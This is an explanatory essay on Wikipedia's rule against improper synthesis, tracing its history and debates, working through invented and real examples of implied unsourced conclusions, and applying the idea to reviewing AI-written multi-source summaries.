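# Judging whether an AI-generated summary draws conclusions its sources never stated

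## What Wikipedia's ban on synthesis forbids, and why

Improper synthesis is the joining of sourced material to reach or imply a conclusion that no source states. The term comes from Wikipedia, whose volunteer editors usually shorten it to SYNTH. They have had a written rule against it since about 2005 and have argued about the rule ever since. A passage can have this fault even if every fact in it is true and every footnote is accurate, because the fault lies in what the facts imply when combined. AI models that summarise several documents at once can produce text with the same fault, in which each sentence has a good citation but the whole implies a claim that nobody has published.

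Editors may combine sources without committing improper synthesis. Nearly every encyclopedia article draws on more than one source, and Wikipedia's advice essay on combining sources allows a compound statement to rest on several sources even if none of them contains all of it. AI papers often call this "synthesis" too, so the word "improper" is needed to distinguish what Wikipedia forbids.

### The rule

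Wikipedia's no original research policy, as worded in April 2024, defines original research as material "for which no reliable, published source exists". An editor can therefore add original research without investigating anything, by including a personal opinion or idea. A reliable source counts even if it is offline, in any language and from anywhere in the world, and the article need not name it. For example, the statement that Paris is the capital of France needs no citation, because everyone knows that sources for it exist.

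Wikipedia has two other core content policies. Verifiability requires that readers be able to check material against a reliable source, so editors must cite a source for every quotation and for anything that someone has challenged or probably will. Neutral point of view requires editors to present the existing views on a subject and indicate how widely people hold them. Editors applying these two policies can still miss improper synthesis. Someone who checks each footnote separately will find good sources for A and B, and someone who looks for bias may find none, since a new conclusion can be stated in a neutral tone.

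Wikipedia's synthesis clause bars editors from combining material from several sources to "reach or imply a conclusion not explicitly stated by any source". In the policy's example, one reliable source says A, another says B, and an editor may not join them to imply a C that neither mentions. An editor may include "A and B, therefore C" only if a reliable source has already published the same argument about the article's topic.

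Because of that last condition, an editor cannot use a scholar's general argument about one case to draw a conclusion about another, since applying the argument to a new case is itself the original step. The clause applies whether or not C follows, so it excludes even a valid argument if no one has published it.

The clause also covers different parts of a single source. If the source states A in one context and B in another and never connects them, the editor may not connect them. Suppose a company's annual report states in one chapter that the company cut its safety staff, and in another that accidents rose. An editor who writes "the company cut its safety staff, and accidents rose" suggests that the cuts caused the rise, which the report never states.

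Editors may still summarise. The policy recommends it, provided they put the material into their own words "without changing its meaning or implication". It also allows translation and straightforward readings of maps and charts. Routine calculations, such as adding sourced figures or working out someone's age, are allowed if editors agree that the result is correct and meaningful. Analysis has to come from a secondary source, one that is at least a step removed from events and interprets primary material (diaries, court records, census tables, reports of a new experiment). For example, an editor may cite a novel for its plot but needs to cite a critic for its meaning. Editors dispute many borderline cases, but the policy's own two examples are meant to be clear.

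### The United Nations and the plagiarism dispute

The first example is a single sentence that gives the United Nations' stated objective, to maintain international peace and security, and then adds "but since its creation there have been 160 wars throughout the world". Each half may have an excellent source. An undated draft in Wikipedia's no original research sandbox, a page where editors try out wording, explains the problem more explicitly than the policy does: the sentence draws no conclusion, but the pairing implies that the UN has failed to maintain world peace.

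In the policy's second version of the sentence, the UN's objective and the number of wars stay the same, but the second half reads "and since its creation there have been only 160 wars throughout the world". This wording implies that the UN has succeeded.

Both versions lack a standard of comparison. Whether 160 wars is a lot depends on how many there were before the UN existed, or how many there would have been without it, and neither the charter's statement of purpose nor a tally of wars settles that. "But" implies that the number is disappointing, and "only" implies that it is low. A historian who published either judgment would have to choose a baseline and defend it against other historians, while the editor implies the judgment with a single word and doesn't defend it. Removing the loaded words would probably not fix the sentence, because putting the UN's goal of keeping peace next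 to the number of wars still invites the comparison.

The second example comes from a real Wikipedia article about a quarrel between two authors, whom the policy calls Smith and Jones. Smith accused Jones of plagiarism for copying references from another author's book. Jones answered that scholars may properly use other people's books to find new references. A paragraph reporting this exchange is acceptable because every sentence has a source that refers to the dispute.

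An editor then added a paragraph about *Writing with Sources*, a Harvard manual. The editor wrote that if Jones did not consult the original sources, this went against the manual's advice to cite the source one actually consulted. The editor added that the manual does not call breaking this rule "plagiarism", which it defines as using a source's information, ideas, words or structure without citing them. The paragraph ends without applying that definition to Jones, but the policy still classes it as original research because it expresses the editor's own opinion that, by the Harvard definition, Jones did not commit plagiarism.

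Every statement in the added paragraph may be true. Anyone with a copy of the manual can check what it recommends and how it defines plagiarism. But the manual contains nothing about Smith or Jones. The editor chose it as the standard, decided which passages applied, and arranged them to imply that Jones did not plagiarize. To keep the paragraph, the editor would need a reliable source that comments on this specific dispute and makes the same point about the manual.

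The conclusion that there was no plagiarism is open to dispute even under the Harvard definition. A list of references is information, so somebody could reasonably argue that taking one from another author's book without crediting the book fits that definition. That reading may be wrong, but the paragraph gives readers no hint that the point is disputable, because it looks like two plain facts about a style guide.

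The two examples fail in different ways, so readers have to detect them differently. In the United Nations sentence, a word or two suggest much of the unsourced conclusion, and an alert reader can point to them. No single word is loaded in the Harvard paragraph. There, the editor applied a manual's general rule to a case the manual does not discuss, and a reader can see that only by asking where the manual came from and who thought it relevant.

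### From physics cranks to historians

The rule began as a way to deal with amateur physics theories. In July 2003 a subscriber to Wikipedia's mailing list raised three articles, among them "Plasma cosmology" and "Dynamic theory of gravity". Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, replied in *Crackpot articles* (Wales, 2003) that he knew too little physics to judge them, but he proposed a way to sort them. If the concepts were valid, editors should repair the articles. If they were well-known crackpot ideas, Wikipedia should have articles that identified them as ideas scientists reject. If one anonymous crank had made them up, editors should delete them, "not for being false, but for failing the test of confirmability".

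So in 2003 the rule already applied whether or not a claim was true. It did not yet include the idea that an editor could break it using only good sources.

Wales gave the reason in two posts from December 2004, which editors copied into a rewrite of the policy then under way, *No original research (draft rewrite 5th December 2004 to 5th February 2005)*. On 3 December, Wales recalled that the phrase "original research" began as a practical answer to physics cranks. Wikipedia's editors are badly placed to judge whether a novel theory of physics is true, but they can check whether a reputable journal has published it. Wales held that the same principle applied to history. On 6 December, Wales added that an article could make no new low-level claims and still be effectively original research if it combined existing work in a non-standard way. This happened most often in history, where some editors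 built new narratives from primary sources. Even when their citations were accurate, Wikipedia had no good way to judge whether they had combined the material reasonably.

Wales partly blamed the problem on a lack of respect for history as a profession. He said that people who see at once why an encyclopedia should not build a new theory of physics from published experiments "may fail to see how the same thing applies to history". The remark was still in a footnote to Wikipedia's no original research policy in 2024.

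The synthesis clause grew out of that second post. The draft's definition of original research takes in any new interpretation, analysis or synthesis of published material that would amount to a "novel narrative or historical interpretation", and it credits those words to Wales. By 10 March 2005 the definition was drawing fire on the policy's talk page, where editors discuss its wording. In *No original research/Archive 2*, which preserves the discussion, an editor named Maurreen called the definition too broad and the changes major, and wanted the wider community to hear of them. That places the arrival of the clause between December 2004 and early March 2005. The formula with A, B and C and the two worked examples are not in the draft, so they look like later additions. (A Wikipedia editor could not put this dating into an article, since it comes from joining an email to a complaint.)

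Editors on the same talk page clarified what "new" was supposed to mean. One of them, Dr Zen, pointed out that they would surely want to cover a professor's new theory if one appeared next week, and that the objection was only to theories invented by Wikipedians. SlimVirgin, one of the main defenders of the rewrite, agreed that "unpublished" would be a better word. SlimVirgin also wanted the word "reputable" to keep limiting which publications counted. Without such a limit, anyone could print a theory privately and then cite it. Wikipedia's arbitration committee, a panel of editors that rules on disputes, had already found in 2004 that supporters of the political activist Lyndon LaRouche were engaged in original research when they quoted LaRouche's own work.

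### Why truth is not the test

Wikipedia's draft policy explained the reasoning with a story about Stephen Hawking. An editor is writing about Hawking's Theory X, which has appeared in peer-reviewed journals. The editor meets Hawking, who says over a beer that the theory is rubbish. Although this is true and important, and comes from Hawking himself, the editor may not write it, because readers don't know who the editor is. They can't all call to check, and if they did, they would have no reason to believe the answer.

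Under the draft, the editor can still get the story into Wikipedia by taking it to a newspaper, perhaps with a tape of the conversation. A reporter would check it, followed by one or more of the newspaper's editors and possibly lawyers. Hawking, the publisher and other academics would have a chance to respond. If the newspaper prints the story, Wikipedia can cite it. If no reputable outlet will publish it, the material stays out, however sure the Wikipedia editor is. The draft's threshold for inclusion is verifiability, not truth. Wales applied the same test to opinions that almost nobody holds, which he said do not belong in the encyclopedia "whether it's true or not, whether you can prove it, or not".

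The Hawking story, though, is about a fact from a private conversation, which readers can't inspect. The argument for banning synthesis has to be a little different, because readers can look up A and B and consider whether C follows. One might fairly ask why an anonymous editor's identity matters in that case.

Wales gave the better answer in his post of 6 December, which concerns who is competent to judge the combination. A reader who checks A and B learns nothing about D, which the editor left out. The reader still doesn't know whether specialists consider the Harvard manual a sensible standard for judging a quarrel between two authors, or whether they think a raw count of wars measures anything. Reviewers and rival scholars ask those questions before and after publication, but a Wikipedia article goes through no such process. The footnotes may even make matters worse, because a reader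 who finds both accurate will tend to trust the whole sentence, including the unfootnoted part that the editor made up.

Some editors pointed out early that the ban also does harm. On the talk page in March 2005, an editor called Wetman warned that unless the rules allowed for what suits each subject, they would lead to "needless interference and groundless petty tyrannies". Wetman's examples were a sensible article on Woody Woodpecker that cited nothing and a passage about neckties as signs of membership. Wetman argued that sensible remarks about mythology or painting often cannot be proved, and that if editors deleted all of them, many articles would shrink to "a mere tissue of cited quotations". Wetman also thought that the people who shouted "original research" were often just ignorant of the subject.

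SlimVirgin replied that the policy required a credible publication, not proof, for any claim that someone had challenged or was likely to challenge, and that most sentences in most articles would never be challenged. SlimVirgin agreed that editors needed flexibility but did not want to write it into the rule, because some would abuse it. Slrubenstein, another editor, defended even ignorant challenges, arguing that if one editor asks a stupid question about a passage, many readers are probably asking it too, and that answering it with a source improves the article.

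These replies work well enough for unsourced remarks about woodpeckers, but less well when a competent editor uses good sources to make a correct argument that no one has published. Wikipedia gives up some true conclusions so that its volunteers don't have to decide which unpublished conclusions are true. That seems a reasonable trade for an encyclopedia written by strangers, but it was made for that setting and doesn't show that an unpublished conclusion is a bad one.

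### Terms for checking a summary

People who evaluate AI-written text use terms that do not exactly match Wikipedia's. Attribution is the relation between a statement and an identified source that supports it. A summary is faithful if it says nothing its source material does not support. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, and many automatic measures estimate entailment with a trained model. An implied conclusion is a claim that the text never states but that a reader takes from its wording, order or choice of material.

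Each half of the United Nations sentence is attributed to a source, and together the two sources entail the whole sentence, read literally, because "but" changes neither the objective nor the number of wars. They also entail the version with "only", so two sentences with opposite messages pass the same literal test. Neither source supports the implied conclusion that the UN has failed or succeeded. Whether a summary that conveys such a conclusion counts as faithful depends on whether "says" includes "implies".

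A derived conclusion is a claim that follows logically from the sources taken together but that none of them states. Suppose one source reports that every member of a committee voted for a bill, and another that Green was a member on the day of the vote. Together they entail that Green voted for the bill, so a measure based on entailment should accept the claim, but the synthesis clause, read literally, forbids it. The clause's words "reach or imply" cover both conclusions that an editor argues for openly and those that a reader only infers.

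The two vocabularies also differ in which sources count. A Wikipedia editor who wants to defend C may search the whole published record for someone who has already argued it, while a faithfulness check normally considers only the documents that the summary was supposed to summarise. If an AI model joins two articles into a claim that neither contains, its summary is unfaithful even if a third article, which the model never saw, makes the same argument about the same topic. A Wikipedia editor could cite that third article and keep the sentence.

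## Telling a summary from a new conclusion

Summarising a source changes it by leaving things out, rewording it or reordering its facts. So a reviewer can't reject a sentence merely because no source contains it in that form. The reviewer has to check whether any of those changes added a claim, and the surest way is to check each change separately.

An invented town makes this easier to follow. Source 1 reports that the Harwick mill closed in March 2019 with the loss of 400 jobs. Source 2 reports that unemployment in Harwick was 5% in 2018 and 9% in 2020. Source 1 has nothing about unemployment, and Source 2 has nothing about the mill. A writer with only these two sources might produce any of these sentences:

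- The mill closed in 2019 and 400 jobs went.
- Unemployment rose four points from 2018 to 2020.
- The mill closed in 2019 and unemployment was 9% the following year.
- The closure drove unemployment to 9%.
- Unemployment was higher the year after the closure than the year before it.

The 400 jobs and the four points should be easy to accept, while "the closure drove unemployment to 9%" is plainly a new conclusion. Editors who know Wikipedia's policy well could disagree about the rest.

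### A procedure for one sentence

1. Write down what the sentence states, one claim to a line, and then what it implies.
2. For each line, find the passage in a source that contains it.
3. Where no passage contains the line as it stands, list the changes that lead from the sources to the line.
4. Ask of each change whether it added a claim.

For the second step, under Wikipedia's no original research policy, a source directly supports material only if the information is explicitly present in it. Editors should also not rely on unclear passages or passing comments. If Source 2 were a long report on bus services that mentioned Harwick's unemployment figure once, without explaining it, it would be a weak source for the number even though the number matches.

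The hard part is writing down what a sentence implies. It helps to ask why the writer put these facts together, and to write the answer as a full sentence that could be true or false. For example, a reviewer can search the sources for "The closure raised unemployment in Harwick", but not for "The sentence sounds gloomy about the mill". A reviewer who can't put the implied claim into words probably doesn't have an objection yet.

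Leaving something out also counts as a change. Suppose Source 2 had added that the 2020 figure used a new definition of unemployment. A writer who dropped that remark would be making a stronger claim than the source did.

### Paraphrase and translation

"The mill closed in 2019 and 400 jobs went" is an acceptable summary of Source 1. The writer dropped the month and replaced "with the loss of 400 jobs" with a plainer phrase, and neither change adds information.

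A slightly freer paraphrase, such as "The mill closed in 2019 and 400 people lost their jobs," would already be doubtful, because some of the 400 jobs may have been vacant and one person may have held two part-time ones. Most reviewers would accept it, and for most purposes they'd be right. It matters here because the paraphrase changes a count of jobs into a count of people out of work, which looks much more like an explanation of the unemployment figure and makes it easier for anyone who later combines the two sources to connect them.

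Translation carries the same risk, and fewer readers can check the result. Wikipedia's policy allows a faithful translation, but the translator still has to choose among English phrases. If Source 1 had been in French, it might have reported "la suppression de 400 postes", meaning that the owner cut 400 posts. "The owner sacked 400 workers" would sound natural in English but make a different claim. A French source reporting sackings would more likely have used "licenciements". A reviewer who doesn't read French has to ask someone who does to check the wording.

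### Routine calculation

The four-point rise also counts as summary, because it is the difference between two figures from the same source, which presumably measured both in the same way. The figures are rounded, so the true rise could be anywhere from about three points to about five, but "four points" is no more precise than the figures themselves.

Saying that Harwick's unemployment rate "rose 4%" would be wrong, because going from 5% to 9% is a rise of four percentage points, or of 80% relative to the starting figure. It also doesn't follow that the number of unemployed people rose. If Harwick's workforce had shrunk from 10,000 to 5,000, the number of unemployed people would have fallen from 500 to 450.

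Under the policy, editors should not compare statistics from sources that use different methodologies. Suppose the 5% came from a household survey and the 9% from a count of people claiming benefits. Some or all of the four-point difference might then come from how the two offices counted. Editors may show their working in a footnote, which at least gives readers a chance to notice the problem.

Editors have disagreed over even simpler arithmetic. In November 2010, an editor called Johnfos asked when a calculation becomes original research on Wikipedia's no original research noticeboard, where editors bring suspected cases for others to judge (*No original research/Noticeboard/Archive 16*, 2010). Another editor, Professor marginalia, offered the rule of thumb that a calculation is no longer routine once somebody raises reasonable questions about the result, and that the article should then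 go back to published figures. A third participant objected that there was nothing to question, since the source gave 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year and converting that to an average power only meant dividing by the number of hours in a year. This participant thought the only real issue was too much precision.

Two billion kilowatt-hours divided by 8,760 hours is 228,311 kilowatts. But "2 billion" may be a rounded figure for anything between 1.5 and 2.5 billion, so the answer could be anywhere from about 171,000 to 285,000. The division is routine, but an article that gives the last five digits makes a claim that the source never made. "Roughly 230,000 kilowatts" would be better, and "about 200,000" would be safer still. Professor marginalia's rule would have caught the problem, though it also gives a stubborn objector considerable power, since editors then have to agree on which questions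 are reasonable.

*No original research/Noticeboard/Archive 46* (2021), from Wikipedia, records an August dispute in which correct arithmetic produced a meaningless number. A table of historians' rankings of American presidents included an average rank for each president. Alanscottwalker pointed out that a president could be 30th in one poll and 44th in another just because the polls covered different numbers of presidents. A president who came last in both would average 37th, which looks like seven places above the bottom in a list of 44. Alanscottwalker suggested using a median or dropping the summary column. S Marshall objected to the whole table, calling it an attempt by editors at a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of separate studies). S Marshall would let editors do statistical calculations only where all the figures verifiably came from sources with exactly the same methodology.

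S Marshall's rule is too strict for everyday use, since statistical offices often revise their methods and few long series would satisfy it. But it gives the right answer for the presidents. The policy requires a result to be both correct and a meaningful reflection of the sources, and people who check sums tend to check only whether it is correct.

The Wikipedia essay *Counting and sorting are not original research* takes a permissive view, extending the site's allowance for calculation to counting, sorting and ranking. It is advice from some contributors, not policy. Counting is one of the safest kinds of arithmetic, but it still requires someone to decide what to count. For example, whether "Harwick lost three factories in the 2010s" is true depends on whether a bakery counts as a factory and whether a firm that moved two miles up the road counts as lost.

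### Broader categories

Compressing a text usually means replacing specific descriptions with general ones. A summary can safely change "400 jobs were lost" to "hundreds of jobs were lost", or "a textile mill closed" to "a factory closed", because the specific thing certainly belongs to the general category and the general wording adds no judgment.

"Harwick lost its main employer" is a new conclusion, because Source 1 gives the size of the loss but doesn't compare the mill with any other employer in town. "Harwick went into economic decline" is worse, because it interprets both the closure and the unemployment figures. One closed mill and two annual percentages don't establish a decline, which depends on wages, new firms, population and the years before and after. The writer may well be right about Harwick, but neither source states that conclusion.

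Wikipedia's policy asks that a summary of an extensive discussion reflect the source's conclusions. A reviewer can therefore check whether the source applies the general label to its own material. If it does, the writer may use it. *These are not original research*, another of Wikipedia's advice essays, takes a relaxed view of collecting related facts under a common heading. But a heading can express the same diagnosis as a sentence. An editor who puts the mill and the unemployment figures under "Economic decline" instead of "Economy" is using them as evidence for a thesis, not just organising them.

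### Simple deduction

In autumn 2009, some Wikipedia editors tried to add an exception for logic to the policy. The first proposal was a "simple syllogism exception", according to *Discussion report for this week* (tedder, Pretzels and colleagues, 2009) in Wikipedia's community newspaper. Several editors feared that the average contributor wouldn't know what a syllogism was. Someone then tried an example instead, saying that if A is in district B, and district B is in province C, an article may state that A is in province C. Another editor reverted that change, fearing that the word "simple" would cause disputes.

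The fear was reasonable, and in April 2024 the policy still made an exception for routine calculations but not for deductions. Editors have kept arguing about this on the talk page of *What SYNTH is not*, an essay against overuse of the synthesis rule. One dispute there is over whether an article may make the simple deduction that A is taller than C when one source states that A is taller than B and another states that B is taller than C.

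The case for allowing it is strong. Any reader who sees the two facts will draw the conclusion without help, and the editor adds no opinion. The policy already allows subtraction, which depends on the same background assumptions. It would be odd to let an editor write that unemployment in Harwick rose four points from 2018 to 2020 but forbid the weaker statement that it was higher in 2020 than in 2018.

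Strict editors answer that a deduction that looks complete often depends on an unstated premise. Suppose A, B and C are towers, and the first source counts A's antenna while the second measures only to the roof. Each comparison can be correct by its own standard even if A, measured to the roof, is shorter than C. The deduction about the district and the province can fail in a similar way if one source dates from before a boundary change. The logic is valid in both cases, but a word means different things in the two sources, and someone who reads only the finished sentence can't see that.

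In an invented case from the same talk page, a shift in definition turns 500 missing soldiers into 500 deserters. A missing soldier may be dead, captured, in the wrong hospital or lost from the records, so calling all 500 deserters assumes that they all left on purpose. Even if a second source reported that the army listed missing men as deserters, a writer could only report how the army listed them. Writing that 500 soldiers deserted, without mentioning the lists, would accuse them all of a crime.

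A reviewer can check a deduction by listing every premise it needs, including obvious ones about dates and definitions, and looking for each in the sources. If they are all there, the deduction is about as reliable as arithmetic. If one is missing, the writer added it. Wikipedia's rule, read literally, forbids the deduction in both cases, but the list helps the reviewer distinguish harmless violations from dangerous ones.

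"Unemployment was higher the year after the closure than the year before it" is a derived conclusion of this sort. Source 1 puts the closure in 2019, so the year before was 2018 and the year after was 2020, and Source 2 has the higher figure for 2020. The hidden premise is that "year" means calendar year. Dropping the month of the closure matters because a reader could take "the year after the closure" to mean the twelve months from March 2019, which fall mostly in 2019, a year for which Source 2 has no figure.

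A writer can fix that by naming the years, but the sentence has a bigger problem. "Unemployment was higher in 2020 than in 2018" is enough to compare the two years, so using the mill's closure as the dividing line adds only the suggestion that the closure caused the rise. The sentence follows from the sources but implies something they don't support. A strict editor would remove it, which seems right under Wikipedia's rule unless a source also measures Harwick's unemployment from the mill's closure. An editor who considers only the literal statement would keep it, and an automatic measure of entailment might well accept it too.

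### Juxtaposition

Readers assume that a writer who puts two facts side by side has a reason. Nearly everybody who reads "Anna went to the bank and borrowed £5,000" will conclude that the bank lent her the money, though she may have borrowed it from someone else. Merging short sentences into longer ones, which is ordinary good style, strengthens this effect.

"The mill closed in 2019 and unemployment was 9% the following year" joins two sourced facts with "and". Taken literally, it requires no deduction beyond knowing that 2020 followed 2019, but it implies that the closure raised unemployment. The sentence omits the 5%, so readers have to guess whether 9% was high for Harwick, and they will probably guess that it was. If unemployment had been 12% in 2018, the same sentence would have been just as accurate but would have misled readers about whether unemployment was rising or falling.

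The date makes the suggestion worse, because the Covid-19 pandemic pushed up unemployment across much of the world in 2020. Neither source mentions the pandemic, so a summary confined to them leaves the mill as the only explanation.

The best argument on the other side is that every arrangement of facts implies something. Moving the unemployment figure to another paragraph may imply that it had nothing to do with the mill, and leaving it out may imply that the closure did no harm. Chronological order suggests causes, and so does putting the most important fact first. An editor who applied the words "or imply" literally could object to any paragraph with two facts in it, and nobody could write an encyclopedia under that rule. *What SYNTH is not* responds to this concern by saying that putting facts side by side is not in itself synthesis, and that an editor who objects should be able to explain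 what new claim the passage makes.

Editors on the essay's talk page disagreed about whether three census facts in a row, each with a source, implied a fourth claim. Whether such facts do depends largely on what they are about. Three population figures for Harwick, ten years apart, imply at most that the population rose or fell, which the figures themselves establish. But if the three facts are that the share of residents born abroad rose, the median income fell, and the number of empty houses rose, most readers will take them as describing the effects of immigration, which no census table does.

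Courts have faced the same difficulty, because true statements can damage someone's reputation by what they suggest. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Defamation by implication claim must go to jury* describes dog dealer Julian Toney's lawsuit against the television station WCCO over a May 1992 report on dealers who sold stolen dogs to research institutions. The trial court ruled for the station on every statement Toney complained of. On appeal, retired Supreme Court justice Byron White wrote that under Minnesota law a speaker can defame someone by putting facts together in a way that implies a damaging connection, or by leaving facts out. A jury could find a defamatory meaning in statements that looked innocent.

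The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, describes a newspaper report that a woman shot Mrs Nichols after finding her own husband at the Nichols home. Readers were left to assume an affair, because the paper did not report that Mr Nichols and some neighbours were also in the house. The court held that the literal truth of the individual statements was no defence. The blog calls such decisions rare. Every statement omits something, and one can always argue that the full story would have given a somewhat different impression, so courts usually require a very strong implication before they hold a true statement against anyone.

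That threshold helps answer the worry about banning all writing. A reviewer can accept that every arrangement implies something and act only where the implication is so strong and specific that most readers would come away with the same unsourced claim. Wikipedia has reason to use a lower threshold than a court does, since removing a sentence is much less serious than a libel judgment. A court also asks whether the implied claim is false, so Mrs Nichols would have lost if there had been an affair, whereas a Wikipedia editor needs to know only that nobody has published the claim.

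On that basis, "the mill closed in 2019 and unemployment was 9% the following year" fails when it stands alone or appears in an article about the mill. Unemployment is relevant there only as a consequence of the closure, and nearly every reader will take it as one. The same two facts would be fine in a table of Harwick's economy that lists unemployment for each year from 2010 and the mill among a dozen other events. So a reviewer who sees a sentence without its surroundings can wrongly pass it or wrongly fail it.

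### Linking words

A linking word adds a relation between facts, and the reviewer can test it by asking what would have to be true for the word to fit. In "Harwick's unemployment was 9% in 2020 despite the closure of the mill", "despite" fits only if the closure should have pushed unemployment above 9%, so the sentence implies that something held it down. "Unemployment reached 9% as the mill's closure took its toll" uses the same two facts to suggest that the closure did damage. As with the United Nations' 160 wars, the writer can convey either message by changing a few words.

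The most troublesome linking words are those that can indicate either time or cause, such as "after", "following" and "amid", because a writer can always say they meant only the order of events. A reviewer should check the order too, as "Unemployment rose after the mill closed" shows. Source 2 gives figures only for 2018 and 2020, so the entire rise might have happened in January and February 2019, while the mill was still running. The sentence sounds more cautious than "because the mill closed", but no source supports even its claim about timing.

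Adjectives and faint praise can imply a conclusion, just as a linking word can. LibreTexts' *Unintended Innuendo*, a chapter of an online logic textbook, includes two recommendation letters that state the same facts about the same student, one favourable and the other not. It also describes a vice-president "who projects the image of being honest", which may be accurate but leaves the reader thinking that the vice-president is less honest than the image. Similarly, a summary that says "the company described the closure as unavoidable" can hint that the closure was avoidable. If a source reports that the company used the word, the sentence is literally accurate, but the reviewer still has to decide whether the source expressed the same doubt.

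### Explicit inference

"The closure drove unemployment to 9%" explicitly states that unemployment rose, that the closure caused the rise, and that the closure was enough to account for all of it. Source 2 supports the first claim, but neither source supports the other two.

The sentence may also be false. If Harwick's workforce were 40,000, the 400 lost jobs would account for only one percentage point even if all 400 workers lived in the town and stayed unemployed through 2020, and the other three points would need a different explanation. If the workforce were 10,000, the lost jobs would equal exactly four points, but that match wouldn't show that the sentence was true, because some of the workers may have commuted from elsewhere, retired or found new jobs within weeks, while other people in Harwick lost their jobs.

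Writers who sense the problem often soften the verb and write that "the closure may have contributed to the rise in unemployment". This is easier to believe, but it is still a new claim, because no source has suggested that the closure was even a possible cause. LibreTexts makes the same point about calling an opponent a "possible liar", which suggests the charge without fully making it.

The writer needs a source about Harwick that connects the mill with unemployment. Under Wikipedia's rule, a study showing that mill closures generally raise local unemployment isn't enough. The sentence also has to match the strength of the source's claim. If a regional economist attributed one of the four percentage points to the mill, "the closure drove unemployment to 9%" would still be wrong, even though a footnote would seem to support it.

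## How editors enforce the rule, and how consistently

Suppose an editor adds "The closure drove unemployment to 9%" to a Wikipedia article about Harwick, with footnotes to both sources. A second editor reads both and finds that neither connects the mill with unemployment. The second editor can delete the sentence, reword it or leave it in place with a warning, and the first editor can undo any of these changes. Normally no official decides between them, so they have to persuade each other or bring in other editors.

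### From a tag to an outcome

Editors usually flag a doubtful passage with an inline tag, a few words in square brackets straight after it. Wikipedia's essay on handling original research, which is advice and not policy, recommends a tag for suspected original research. Editors also have a tag for suspected synthesis, and Wikipedia's verifiability policy mentions another for text that fails verification, meaning that someone checked the cited source and didn't find the claim. The Harwick sentence could fairly get any of these tags, so counting only one kind will miss some cases.

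If the problem affects a whole section or article, an editor can put a banner at the top. The banner warns of "synthesis of material which does not verifiably mention or relate to the main topic" and directs readers to a discussion on the talk page, according to Capipedia's *Template:Synthesis/doc*, a copy of the banner's instructions. That wording fits the Harvard manual in the plagiarism dispute but not the Harwick sentence, because both of that sentence's sources are about the town.

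A tag means that one editor suspects a problem. The essay suggests waiting seven days for a source before removing tagged text, unless the text is clearly false, ridiculous or offensive. The policy sets no fixed period, but it requires editors to remove contentious, badly sourced material about living people immediately.

Under the policy, the burden of proof lies with whoever adds or restores material, who must cite a reliable source that directly supports it. Once that editor has supplied a source they honestly think is good enough, anyone who removes the text has to name a specific problem. Improper synthesis usually has footnotes, so the challenger has to explain the objection, but a sentence such as "Neither source connects the mill with unemployment" is enough. The first editor then has to quote a passage that makes the connection or find another source that does. The challenger doesn't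 have to prove that no such source exists, which would mean searching everything ever published.

Finding the source doesn't guarantee that the sentence stays. Editors still have to agree that it improves the article, and the policy makes whoever wants to include it responsible for getting that agreement.

The two editors would normally argue on the article's talk page first. If they can't agree, either can ask for opinions on the no original research noticeboard or open a request for comment, which puts a set question to editors across the site. More people then judge the dispute, but the test is still whether a passage in a reliable source makes the claim.

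Editors can insist on this rule firmly, as in a dispute from October 2016 (*No original research/Noticeboard/Archive 38*). An editor, Falconfly, had been adding claims that the volaticotheres, an extinct group of mammals, could fly under their own power. Falconfly argued from their finger bones and from a paper that used the word "volant", which can mean flying or gliding. Another editor, HCA, asked for a peer-reviewed article that clearly stated that these animals could or might have flown. HCA added that if Falconfly thought the case was strong, it belonged in a paleontology journal. Falconfly never produced such an article in the discussion.

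Editors sometimes simply delete the claim. In June 2017 an editor called Hijiri 88 questioned a statement in the article on the actor Peter Dinklage that the film *Prince Caspian* was a commercial success. The statement was apparently based on the film's worldwide takings exceeding its production budget. Hijiri 88 pointed out that marketing had cost another $175 million, which left a return of only about 5%. Another editor, Nil Einne, added that subtraction may be routine, but takings minus budget is not profit. A third editor deleted the sentence because the cited source didn't contain the claim.

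### "Spicer's claims and allegations were false"

In July 2017, editors on Wikipedia's no original research noticeboard argued over a sentence about White House press secretary Sean Spicer's claims about the crowd at Donald Trump's inauguration (*No original research/Noticeboard/Archive 39*). The sentence began "According to rapid transit ridership data", also mentioned photographs, and concluded that "Spicer's claims and allegations were false". Its footnotes cited CNN, *The New York Times* and a Swiss newspaper.

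An editor called Hidden Tempo removed it, saying that none of the three sources called the claims false. Marek, a volunteer, put it back with the comment "they say it. It's called paraphrasing."

On the noticeboard, an editor who signs as TFD quoted the CNN article, which said Spicer had called the audience the largest ever to witness an inauguration, "contradicting all available data". Spicer had also said that 420,000 people used the Washington Metro that day, against 317,000 for Barack Obama's last inauguration. CNN reported that the correct figures were 570,557 that day and 782,000 for Obama's. Another editor, Lord Mondegreen, noted that this came in a passage about "several specific misstatements of fact".

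Hidden Tempo replied that editors may not infer anything from a source, which "either says the statement is false or it doesn't". TFD called the sentence "basic reading comprehension". Another participant said plenty of other sources used the word "false", and Hidden Tempo invited them to add some, but nobody in the discussion reported doing so. Volunteer Marek accused Hidden Tempo of refusing to listen, and the thread ended without a formal decision. The sentence is still in the article, with one comma added.

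The majority was right about the word, because a misstatement of fact is a false statement and a rule requiring the source's exact word would forbid paraphrase. But Hidden Tempo made a better objection that the others didn't answer: the sentence attributes the verdict to ridership data, when journalists had compared the data with Spicer's claims. "Claims and allegations" is also too broad. Spicer was counting people who watched around the globe, and neither Metro ridership nor photographs of the crowd can be used to work out how many did. So the sentence was an acceptable paraphrase of CNN on the Metro figures but went too far on the rest. Both sides, however, treated keeping or deleting the whole sentence as the only options.

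### The Council of Europe and the Cass Review

Another dispute, from January 2025 in *No original research/Noticeboard/Archive 53*, is closer to the policy's formula of "A and B, therefore C". It concerns the Cass Review, an independent review of gender services for young people in England. In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, had published a report that questioned offering puberty blockers only to patients in clinical trials. The Council argued that it is doubtful whether consent is free if joining a trial is the only way to get treatment. Editors put quotations from the report in the "criticism" section of the Cass Review article.

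An editor called Void if removed objected that the report never mentions the review. The report cites an English policy from 2023, before the review's final report came out in April 2024. Loki answered that the health service had carried out the policy on the review's recommendation, so the Council's criticism of the policy was also criticism of that recommendation. Lewisguile added that the restriction to trials was already a key recommendation in the review's interim report.

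Void if removed counted five editors who thought the addition was not original research and two who thought it was. Lewisguile then pointed to a *New York Times* article that the section already cited. Lewisguile said the article reported that the ban on puberty blockers resulted from the review and that several members of parliament had used the Council's points to object to it. Void if removed replied, "That NYT source is all it would have taken, next time start with that."

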